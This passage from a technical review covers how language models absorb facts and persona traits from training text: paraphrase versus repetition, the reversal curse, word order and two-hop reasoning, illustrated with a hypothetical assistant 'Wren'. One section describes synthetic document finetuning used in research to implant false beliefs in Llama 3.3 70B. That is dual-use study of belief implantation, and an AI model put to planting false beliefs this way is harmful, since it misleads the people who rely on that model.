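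Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found a more limited benefit from paraphrases when they continued training OLMo 2 models on recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. For models with at least 7 billion weights, nine paraphrases of each document helped when the batch size (the number of text sequences processed before each update to the weights) was small. At a batch size of 256, the original document worked about as well. At 1,024, paraphrases gave no consistent advantage. Paraphrases slightly harmed the smallest model, which had a billion weights.

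Lee and colleagues think larger batches help because they mix more unrelated text into each update, which also keeps the model from fitting one wording too closely. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and trained only on biographies. A developer who finetunes a model almost entirely on a persona document is probably closer to those conditions than one who mixes the document into general pretraining data.

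Some developers rewrite factual text for much larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's work as the motivation for adding rewritten versions of factual documents to its training data. Extending the rewriting to a wider collection of web documents raised the score on a test of factual questions by about 3 percentage points in a short training run. This gain is useful but much smaller than the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, because ordinary web text already describes many facts in several ways, so rewriting adds less.

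### From employers to character traits

None of these experiments tested a character trait. When asked, a model can name an employer in a short, definite answer, but candour has to show in its replies about other things. As with Berglund and colleagues' chatbots, linking candour to Wren's name might make the trait easier to report without changing how Wren behaves.

Still, a persona document is much like a single biography in a fixed order. It introduces the assistant by name, perhaps calls it "it" for several paragraphs, and always covers the same traits in the same order. A model that trains on it repeatedly can predict the sentence about candour from the paragraph before. The biography results suggest that the developer should vary the order and combination of traits, and use Wren's name in the sentences that describe them. Both changes are easy to try, but a program that paraphrases the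 document sentence by sentence wouldn't make either change.

The biographies use the same templates for 100,000 people, so a model has to use the name to tell them apart. But if Wren is the only assistant in the training text, and every document about it says that it admits doubt, the model can predict the trait without using the name. It might then learn that assistants in general admit doubt. That could be harmless, or even useful, if the model only ever runs as Wren, but it would be a problem for a developer who wants several assistants with different characters. If the training text also described other assistants with other habits, the model would need the name to predict which habits each assistant has.

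## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

Allen-Zhu and Li's questions always went from a name to a fact, such as from Anya's name to her employer. Getting from facts to a name is much harder. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave models trained on the same biographies all six of a person's details and asked for the name. With ordinary training, the models got none right, even after practising on questions about other people.

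Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, define it quite strictly. Suppose a model trains on "A is B", where A is a name and B is a description. When the model later sees B, it is no likelier to produce A than a random name A′:

p(A | B) ≈ p(A′ | B)

In other words, training in one direction gives no measurable help in the other.

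### Invented people, each with one fact

To test this, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text always gave the name first for 30 people and the description first for another 30. It described 30 more people in both orders, in separate documents, in case the model could learn from them that such facts are reversible. Each sentence had 30 paraphrases that kept its order. The largest GPT-3 model then answered questions with new wording.

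| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50 per cent is low partly because only exact answers counted, and descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names.)

A model might give the right name a slightly higher probability but still not produce it, so the team also compared the log-probabilities of the right name and a random one. In 12 training runs across four model sizes, they found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12, the right name was slightly less likely on average.

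Paraphrases that kept the same order didn't help. All the scores in the table, including the reversed score of zero, come from models that trained on 30 wordings of each fact. The smallest GPT-3 model still had a reversed score of zero after training on 100 wordings of each of 100 facts. A developer should therefore treat word order as a separate kind of variation, because rewordings that all begin with the name give the model practice in only one direction.

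Training on some people's facts in both orders didn't help the model reverse facts about the others either. In the biography experiments, by contrast, varied text about "celebrities" made facts about other people much easier to extract.

The models could reverse a statement when the team put it in the prompt, and every GPT-3 model did so at least 96 per cent of the time.

### Real celebrities and instructions

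The best-known example of the curse involves Tom Cruise. GPT-4 could name his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it couldn't name her son. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it identified them 79 per cent of the time. They then took the 1,573 resulting parent-child pairs, gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child. With ten attempts at each pair, it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of them.

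The GPT-4 result on celebrities' parents is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, so that training probably isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that text about celebrities' parents usually puts the celebrity first.

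Berglund and colleagues also tested instructions, which are closer to persona documents than facts about film directors are. Each instruction paired a question with an answer, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One version put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). The training text also included worked examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 pairs, and the team tested Llama-1 models on the rest. The models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when the instructions put the question first, but less than 7 per cent when they put the answer first. The team thinks those few correct answers were probably due to chance.

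### Why forward training leaves the reverse association alone

The probability of a text can be worked out from left to right or from right to left, as Golovneva and colleagues point out:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = ∏ p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, x_T)

Both versions are correct, but next-token prediction trains only the first. A sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" trains the model to predict her film from her name, and never to predict her name from the film. In principle, a model could recover the reverse probability from the forward ones with Bayes' rule:

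p(A | B) = p(A) p(B | A) / Σ p(A′) p(B | A′)

But it would have to consider every possible name A′ to do this, and nothing in ordinary text generation carries out that search.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would be sensible, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

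Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, show this mathematically in a model so simple that all its weights fit in one matrix, Θ. In the simplest case, each token has its own row and column, and the score for token y after token x is the entry Θₓᵧ. The loss on the training pair "x y" is then

L = −Θₓᵧ + log Σᵥ exp(Θₓᵥ)

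Every term is in row x, so training changes only that row. The score for the reverse pair, Θᵧₓ, is in row y. For the pair "Wren candid", training raises the entry in Wren's row and candid's column but doesn't change the entry in candid's row and Wren's column.

Tokens in real models share weights, so Zhu and colleagues also considered tokens represented by random vectors with many dimensions. They included other pairs in both orders, but trained the model on the test pair in only one. With high probability, the training loss L and the reversal loss L_rev then satisfy

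L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t, where ε can be very small if the vectors have enough dimensions. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the reversal loss is still at least 93 per cent of where it began. They derive a similar asymmetry for one-layer transformers, a simplified version of the usual language-model design, and confirm it experimentally in transformers with several layers. The proofs don't cover full-sized models, but they do explain why more training on the forward sentence is a poor remedy.

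A loss function that treated both directions alike would have its own problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. Many assistants admit doubt, so "Wren admits doubt" doesn't imply that an assistant that admits doubt is Wren. A fair test of reversal needs a description that fits only one person or assistant.

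### The answer may depend on the kind of question

A model that can't produce a name may still recognize it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six chat models on facts about the same sort of invented people, then gave them open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The scores below are for questions that gave the description and asked for the name.

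| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After training with the name first, the models failed the open questions but did well on multiple-choice questions, where the right name was among the options. After training with the description first, they answered the open questions easily, but their multiple-choice scores were close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

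Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recalling facts from names. When they asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name at least 70 per cent of the time. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When it had to choose between his name and three others, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

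Lin and colleagues take the good multiple-choice scores as evidence that models understand that A and B are equivalent, but this may credit the models with too much. The prompt narrows the search to four names, so a model can recall what it knows about each and choose the one that fits, which requires only the forward association.

The bias was also hard to remove by training. Lin and colleagues raised the number of training passes over the description-first facts from 3 to 20, and separately added practice questions about other people. Neither change brought the multiple-choice scores for the original people much above chance. Neither order is best for every use, which is a good reason to include both.

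### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to state each fact in both orders. This needs no change to the training method, but someone or some model has to write the reversed sentences. These have to cover every fact that matters, because training on reversals of some facts doesn't seem to help a model reverse others. A model can write some of them. Lampinen and colleagues solved reversals by adding statements that a model had inferred from the training text.

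Golovneva and colleagues automate the process with reverse training, which adds a backwards copy of each text. One version reverses the word order but keeps names and titles intact, so Daphne's sentence becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Another version cuts the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the chunks. The model learns these copies almost as a second language, and what it learns carries over to normal English.

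Other remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used GLM, a model that can learn by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. If the blank covers Daphne's name, the model has to predict it from her film. The paper also adapted this method for Llama by letting each token draw on later text during training. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested a simpler method, which puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence and trains the model to predict the complete one.

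In all the results below, the training text named an invented person before giving facts about them, and the questions asked for the name. The studies divided the data and marked answers in different ways, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Training method | Model | Correct names | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Llama-7B, GLM-2B | 0% | None |
| Backwards copies in chunks (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 99% | Twice as many tokens |
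| Filling in blanks (Lv and colleagues) | GLM-2B, GLM-10B | 88%, 74% | A model designed for it |
| Filling in blanks, adapted for Llama (Lv and colleagues) | Llama-7B, Llama-13B | 68%, 72% | Altered attention during training |
| A copy with blanks, then the full text (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Gemma-3 4B | 45% | Longer training examples |

GLM also scored zero when Lv and colleagues trained it with next-token prediction, so the training objective explains the difference better than the model's design does. But their method had little effect on exact answers when the description came first in training, and it raised Llama's score on reversed maths problems only from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent.

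Reverse training reduces general ability surprisingly little. Golovneva and colleagues trained one model with 1.4 billion weights on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on one trillion tokens read in both directions. The models averaged 49.4 and 48.8 per cent respectively on nine standard benchmarks. A model trained on the same one trillion tokens read only forwards averaged 47.5 per cent. Fresh text is therefore slightly better than reversed text if there is plenty of it, but a persona document is short, and training on a reversed copy as well would take little extra computation.

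Even so, a backwards copy can lead to narrow learning. After reverse training on the biographies, models given all six details named the right person about 99 per cent of the time, but models given only a date of birth almost never did. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model links it to all the details together. This is much like the shortcut that kept the model from recalling Anya's employer. Separate sentences about each detail would presumably help to avoid it.

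The successful methods all give the model practice in predicting the name from other information. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether this matters by blanking out only words outside the name. Scores in the reverse direction fell to zero on all three datasets where they could make the comparison. They also compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found that these were not distinctly closer to each other than the states for different facts. The training seems to add a second association in the reverse direction without merging the two into a single fact, though their probes could only detect linear relationships.

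### Do newer models still have the problem?

Small language models still show the reversal curse. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3 4B scored close to zero on reversed questions when trained with next-token prediction. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned who Alice's husband was but couldn't correctly answer who that man's wife was.

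Ma and colleagues then raised the score to about 50 per cent with statements that seem to add no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They describe this as breaking the curse without reversed data, but the second statement makes the model predict "Alice" from a phrase that refers to Bob, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding. Accuracy also fell from almost 100 per cent for names one token long to 10 per cent for names three tokens long, and the models partly learned to answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

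These models are far smaller than those behind current commercial assistants, so we can't infer from the results how a frontier model would do after the same finetuning. The training data for large models usually includes common facts in both orders, which can hide the problem. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might also list several names and check each one.

GPT-4o could name Pangolin from the chatbot's German replies, but this was a much easier test than finding one name among thirty. It had only three chatbots to choose from and often answered "Pangolin" anyway, so the result isn't clear evidence of an exception to the reversal curse.

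### What word order could mean for Wren

A description of Wren links a name to a behaviour, but in use the model has to get from a situation, such as the question about the chapel bell, to a behaviour. The experiments on facts suggest that training on the description might not teach the model this second link. This is an inference, since none of those experiments tested a character trait.

The original sentence, "Wren says so when it is unsure", also puts the behaviour before the situation, as did the instructions that Llama-1 models failed to follow. "When Wren is unsure, it says so" puts the situation first, which matches the order in which Wren has to use them. A developer could easily include both versions. "The assistant that says so when it is unsure is Wren" would probably improve behaviour less, because Wren rarely has to work out its name from its habits.

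Word order may be only a small part of the problem. The instructions in Berglund and colleagues' experiment quoted the exact question that the model would later see. Wren's sentence contains the word "unsure", but a question about a bell doesn't, so the model would still have to recognize that it was unsure.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could invent twenty assistants with habits that models don't normally have, such as giving distances in furlongs whenever a user mentions a bridge. They would train one copy of a model on descriptions that put the situation first, another on descriptions that put the behaviour first, and a third on an equal mixture. Each copy would get the same number of exposures, in varied wordings. The researchers would then ask each copy about bridges, naming the assistant but not the habit, and compare the replies with those of a copy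 that hadn't been trained on the descriptions. If the first copy used furlongs much more often than the second, word order would matter for behaviour as well as for facts. Repeating the test with descriptions that mention only "old structures" would show whether the advantage remains when the model has to recognize the situation for itself.

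## Repeating a text compared with restating it

Suppose Wren's developer has room in the training data for 300 statements that Wren admits doubt. Each can be a copy of the original sentence or a new wording. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots did better with 300 wordings than with 300 copies, but that comparison doesn't show what the chatbots failed to learn from the copies, or whether copies would be good enough in easier cases.

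### How much the next copy can teach

A model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_c is the logit of the correct token, its probability is

p = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the loss at that position is

−log p = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a number in the model changed slightly. For the correct token's logit, the gradient is

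∂(−log p) / ∂z_c = p − 1

so its size is 1 − p. If the model has memorized Wren's sentence and gives "unsure" a probability of 0.99, another copy produces a gradient of only 0.01 on that token's logit. If a new wording contains a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.2, the gradient there is 0.8, which is eighty times as large.

A large gradient isn't necessarily useful, though. The false sentence "Wren says so when it is Thursday" would produce a gradient of almost 1 on its last word. An accurate but slangy rewording, such as "Wren fesses up when it's stumped", might mostly teach the model to expect slang. The gradient on "stumped" helps only if the weight change it causes also makes Wren more likely to admit doubt in other contexts.

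The gradient on one logit also doesn't determine how far the weights move. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, 24 training steps on one repeated sentence changed the weights more overall than 24 steps on varied examples, although the arithmetic above might suggest the opposite. Identical examples presumably keep pushing the weights in the same direction, while the effects of varied examples partly cancel out. The experiments also used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps.

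Lee and colleagues found the reverse, that paraphrases changed the weights more than repeating the original document did. But when they replaced some of the paraphrases with other kinds of documents about the same material, the weights changed less than with paraphrases alone and the model learned more. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned, and testing the model directly is better.

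### Copies and paraphrases during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the usual data. They repeated 40 of the passages word for word, ten times each, with 100 training steps between exposures, and presented another 40 in ten different wordings each on the same schedule. They then continued ordinary pretraining for another 1,500 steps.

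Throughout, the team measured the log-probability the model assigned to short phrases that completed sentences about each passage. Some sentences came directly from the passage, some reworded it, and others required the model to combine several facts.

Copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, including the rewordings. The model also forgot these gains faster, and by the end the two methods had produced about the same improvement. To compare the rates of forgetting, the team calculated the share of the improvement that remained t steps after its peak:

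R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

where ℓ is the log-probability of the phrase. R fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of t. The table gives the fall for each tenfold increase in t, for the version of OLMo with 7 billion weights. A value of 0.25 means that the model lost a quarter of the peak improvement between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

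| Sentence to complete | Earlier pretraining | Copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 170 billion tokens | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Exact | 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | 170 billion tokens | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reworded | 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combining facts | 170 billion tokens | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Combining facts | 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Paraphrases slowed forgetting in the less trained model, but the advantage had mostly disappeared by 1.5 trillion tokens. Results for a model with a billion weights were mixed. Because the copied and paraphrased passages described different subjects, some of the smaller differences may come from the passages themselves. The experiments also measured only log-probabilities, not whether the model could answer questions.

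Batch size had a much larger effect. Extrapolating from the less trained model, the team estimated that the improvement on exact sentences would vanish after about 100 billion further tokens for copies and 220 billion for paraphrases. When they cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, both estimates fell to between 8 and 9 billion, and copies and paraphrases led to nearly the same rate of forgetting. (These estimates go far beyond the data, since 1,500 steps at the larger batch size cover only about 6 billion tokens.)

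After the first exposure, which helped most, the gain from each one also stayed fairly constant. Ten widely spaced copies evidently hadn't brought the model close to the p = 0.99 case, in which it can learn almost nothing more from another copy. A developer who adds a persona document to pretraining a few times may therefore lose little by leaving the wording unchanged.

### When copies start to do harm

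Exact copies do worse when the model sees them more often and closer together. Lee and colleagues put the same document in every batch and filled the rest with ordinary text. At a batch size of 64, a model with 7 billion weights improved for about 20 exposures, then got sharply worse as it overfitted, fitting the exact training text at the expense of anything else. When the batches instead cycled through the original and nine paraphrases, the model kept improving for about 40 exposures.

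Allen-Zhu and Li found large benefits from varied biographies, while Chang and colleagues found no such benefits from paraphrases. Lee and colleagues argue that batch size explains the difference, since it affected how much paraphrases helped in their own experiments. But Chang and colleagues included a run with batches of 128, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's batch size, and paraphrases still showed no clear advantage in slowing forgetting. The number of exposures may be just as important, since Chang and colleagues used only ten and Allen-Zhu and Li used hundreds.

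O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one example at a time, with no other text in the batch, and every example was about the same fact. Increasing training on a repeated statement from 24 to 192 steps left the model good at recalling the statement but did not consistently improve its answers to questions about the statement's consequences.

Repetition also badly damaged the model's ability to use facts it had learned earlier. After training on twenty facts in succession, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen when each fact was a repeated statement, compared with 46 per cent when each was presented through varied examples. A second set of facts gave 2.9 and 36.8 per cent. For the earlier facts that the model could no longer use at all, 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained something from a later fact. For example, if the latest fact was about a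 metal, the model might answer a question about something else with information about that metal.

The varied examples in this comparison included worked consequences as well as paraphrases, so paraphrasing alone may not explain the whole difference. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that varied examples may have helped the model retain earlier facts partly because they changed the weights less. Still, repeating a single sentence for each trait seems risky when teaching Wren several traits one after another.

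### A test on a much larger model

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) compares three ways of training on Wikipedia text, using an early version of a model with about a trillion weights. Each method gave the model ten exposures to the material. The team then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, ten times | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, ten times | 27.39% |
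| Ten rewritten versions, once each | 28.94% |

Replacing the original with one rewritten version, repeated ten times, accounts for 70 per cent of the total gain. Using ten different versions added only 1.55 percentage points, so the result is weaker evidence for varied wording than it first appears.

A single rewrite may have helped so much because the team asked for varied styles and perspectives, which could have led to text that stated facts more clearly or in a form closer to the test questions. The early model had probably also seen much of Wikipedia already, so even a repeated rewrite would have given it a second wording. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how reliable a 1.55-point difference is.

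Kimi Team later rewrote other large collections of factual text, but each at most twice. Rewriting costs money, and the first rewrite may help considerably more than the tenth. Rewriting can also introduce errors, which is presumably why the team checked the new versions against the originals.

### What repeated data costs overall

Researchers studied repetition long before they applied it to persona documents, mainly because they worried about running out of pretraining text. The early findings conflict, and Lee and colleagues list Hernandez and colleagues' (2022) work on scaling laws for repeated data among the studies in that debate. The best-known result comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that they found up to about four passes through a dataset to be as good as training on the same amount of new text, with diminishing returns after that.

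*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) gives a simple version of the formula behind such predictions. If a dataset has n examples, the k-th pass through it is worth n·δᵏ⁻¹ new examples, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. However many passes there are, the total value can't exceed

n(1 + δ + δ² + …) = n / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.8, for instance, a thousand documents could never be worth more than 5,000 new ones, however many times a model trains on them. The formula implies that extra passes eventually become useless but never harmful.

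Later experiments contradict this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that loss on unseen text started to rise after enough passes through 200 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this rise, but left out most of the affected runs when they fitted their formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* describes the same rise during finetuning. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each extra pass does more damage than the one before, especially when a large model trains on little data.

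Repeating a very small dataset can do severe damage. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million weights trained repeatedly on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss on unseen text reached a low of 4.89 after about five passes, then rose to 7.61 by the 32nd. That increase means the typical probability it gave the correct token fell by a factor of about 15.

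A persona document is much smaller than 7.4 million tokens, but these figures don't apply to it directly because the models trained only on the repeated text. If a persona document is a tiny part of a large mixture, memorizing it can't lower the model's overall loss much, and the other text should help preserve the model's general abilities. The model may still memorize the document. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the link between repetition and verbatim memorization as the best-supported finding in this literature. Verbatim memorization would help Wren quote its own rules accurately, but it is a bad result for a developer who wants Wren to admit doubt about chapel bells.

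### When repetition is enough

The strongest evidence for repetition comes from *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025). They used synthetic document finetuning to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to treat false claims as true, usually with 40,000 different documents per claim. To test whether they needed that many, they used fewer unique documents and repeated them to keep the number of training steps the same. For example, they trained on a set of 2,000 documents twenty times.

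For the more plausible claims, such as one about a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, the team could use far fewer unique documents without weakening the model's apparent belief. Claims that flatly contradicted what the model already knew were harder to teach with fewer unique documents. For one of these, which the team calls the "ignore comment" fact, the model's answers to open-ended questions agreed with the false claim 80 per cent of the time after training on 40,000 unique documents, but only 50 per cent of the time with 2,000.

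This is compatible with the chatbot experiment, because 2,000 synthetic documents already contain a great deal of variety. Repeating them twenty times is very different from repeating one sentence 40,000 times. The experiment also used open-ended questions about the claim, which are a fairly direct test. When Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000, diversity had little effect on answers to direct questions but mattered much more when the model had to use the claim elsewhere.

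For demonstrations, repetition can even work better than more data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training repeatedly on a small set of long worked solutions with training once on a larger set. With the same number of updates, repetition gave better results. It also caused less forgetting, as measured by a general-knowledge test. Learning a worked solution closely may help in a way that memorizing a description does not, because the solution demonstrates the skill itself.

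Repetition is probably enough for Wren if the developer only wants the model to recite the sentence. It is probably also enough if the developer already has a few thousand varied documents and the trait doesn't conflict with what the model has learned about assistants. Admitting doubt should fit easily. A rule that Wren must never use the letter "e" might need more unique text, although no one seems to have tested whether models learn implausible traits the way they learn implausible facts.

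Cost is rarely a good reason to repeat documents instead of generating new ones. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents for each claim with a small Claude model, and estimated that a cheaper model would cost $16. To decide how many documents to generate, the developer could train separate copies of the model for the same number of steps on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 unique documents about Wren, then ask each one about the chapel bell. If the models trained on 2,000 and 10,000 documents admit doubt equally often, the money for the extra documents would be better spent on another trait.

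## Whether a model draws the consequences of what it has read

Documents about Wren can repeat, reword and reorder its sentence about doubt without stating what follows from it, such as that Wren was probably confident of any date it gave without a warning. The developer needs to know which consequences the model will infer and which the training text must state.

In a simpler case, one training document states that Wren works on the library's enquiry desk, and another that the enquiry desk can't renew loans. Together they imply that Wren can't renew loans. Almost any recent model would draw that conclusion if both sentences were in its prompt. If they appeared only in its training data, a model may learn both facts and still miss the conclusion, much as GPT-3 usually failed to connect a chatbot's alias with its task.

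### Two facts that the model knows separately

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this directly by finetuning four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asking two-hop questions, which each required looking up two of those facts. The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and they did well on two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included practice on other two-hop questions. Their loss on the right answers was about the same as on random ones, so they weren't giving the right answers even slightly more probability.

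Models combine facts from pretraining somewhat better. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, disguised with invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models scored at least 94 per cent on questions of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi's score fell to 29 per cent and the other two fell to chance. When the models had to rely on memory, they scored 37 to 64 per cent at two hops and at most 12 per cent at four or more, although they knew every fact involved. The two-hop scores from memory may overstate their ability to combine facts, because ordinary web text sometimes states the conclusion.

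### Why the second step fails

Training on "Wren works on the enquiry desk" makes the model more likely to predict "enquiry desk" after "Wren". Training on the sentence about the desk's loan rule makes it more likely to predict that rule after "enquiry desk". Neither sentence trains it to predict the rule after "Wren", so to answer a question about Wren and loans, the model has to retrieve Wren's desk and then the desk's rule.

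To answer immediately, a language model has to fit both lookups into one pass through its fixed stack of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often completed the first lookup but their higher layers failed to use the result. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) suggests that this happens because finetuning stores the result as an answer to output, while the second lookup needs it as an entity to look up. After reading "Wren", the model may be ready to output "enquiry desk", but it learned the rule about loans from text in which "enquiry desk" was part of the input. If the model writes "enquiry desk" before answering, those words become input, which would explain why written reasoning helps so much.

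Experiments with a redesigned model give this explanation some support. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested questions whose linking entity, like the enquiry desk here, had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard model answered almost none of them. They then built models that run the text through their layers twice and pass the linking entity into the second run as if it were a word in the text. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When one of these models was trained on every token, as ordinary language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined because of errors in the second lookup. Developers therefore can't yet count on a better design to solve the problem.

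### Comparing and classifying stored facts

Models can struggle with even one small operation on a fact they know. In a follow-up to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that had trained on five reworded, shuffled biographies of each person and could give almost anyone's date of birth or subject of study. They finetuned these models on questions that used those facts, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. For other questions, they gave each of the 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. As before, they tested the models on people who did not appear in the finetuning questions.

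Some models practised answering immediately, while others practised with a written hint half the time, so that they named the month or subject before answering. These are the scores after practice on questions about 50,000 people.

| Question | Baseline | Answering immediately | Naming the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one person's birth month later than another's? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
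| Did one person study a luckier subject than another? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier was it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The 95.3 per cent for even months is less impressive than it looks, because there are only twelve months to sort. After practice on 10,000 people, the model scored only 75.9 per cent. When it had to pick the luckier subject, it scored barely above chance even after 2.5 million practice examples. Practice with hints helped little when the model then had to answer without them, and it still scored only 55 per cent on the luckier subject.

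When the model did write the fact down, its main remaining difficulty was recall. After practice on 10,000 people, it named the right birth month 91 per cent of the time. If it guessed on the rest, it would get

0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5 per cent

of the even-month questions right, which is close to the actual 94.2 per cent.

The operations themselves are easy for larger models. GPT-4 could tell, without writing down the sum, whether two small numbers in its prompt added up to an even number. But when it had to compare the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 from memory, it scored 52.3 per cent, barely better than chance.

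Because of the reversal curse, these models couldn't identify a person from their attributes, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that written reasoning can help with this kind of search if the text includes something to search by, such as verse numbers. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. The sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* aren't numbered, and GPT-4 gave the sentence after a given one 65.9 per cent of the time but the sentence before it only 0.8 per cent.

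Current assistants can often reason in writing before they reply, so many of these failures matter less than they did in 2023. But this reasoning only helps if the model recalls the relevant fact. A question about Anya's birth month makes it obvious which fact to recall, while nothing in a question about a chapel bell would remind the model that Wren admits doubt.

### Syllogisms in training and in the prompt

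Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model could reason from sets of invented statements. One set had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appeared in ten training examples with different opening words, and the model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another set had 69 syllogisms, arguments in which two statements imply a third. For example, the training text might state that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The model then had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about troff and yomp.

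The syllogism test is easier in one respect than the example about Wren and loans, because both statements appeared together in the same training example. Finetuning on them gave scores above chance, but the model did much better with the training text in its prompt. The model also did better on the reversed comparisons with the text in its prompt than after finetuning, though by a smaller margin.

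The partial success after finetuning may have come from word association rather than logic. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may come to favour "All X include Z" because it associates the words with each other. This shortcut gives the right answer here but would fail for many other syllogisms. For example, if some X include Y and some Y include Z, it doesn't follow that any X include Z.

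The advantage of putting the documents in the prompt also depends on the model. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the documents in its prompt than after finetuning. The invented words probably made the prompts harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense in a separate test lowered the prompted scores considerably.

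### Adding the missing inferences

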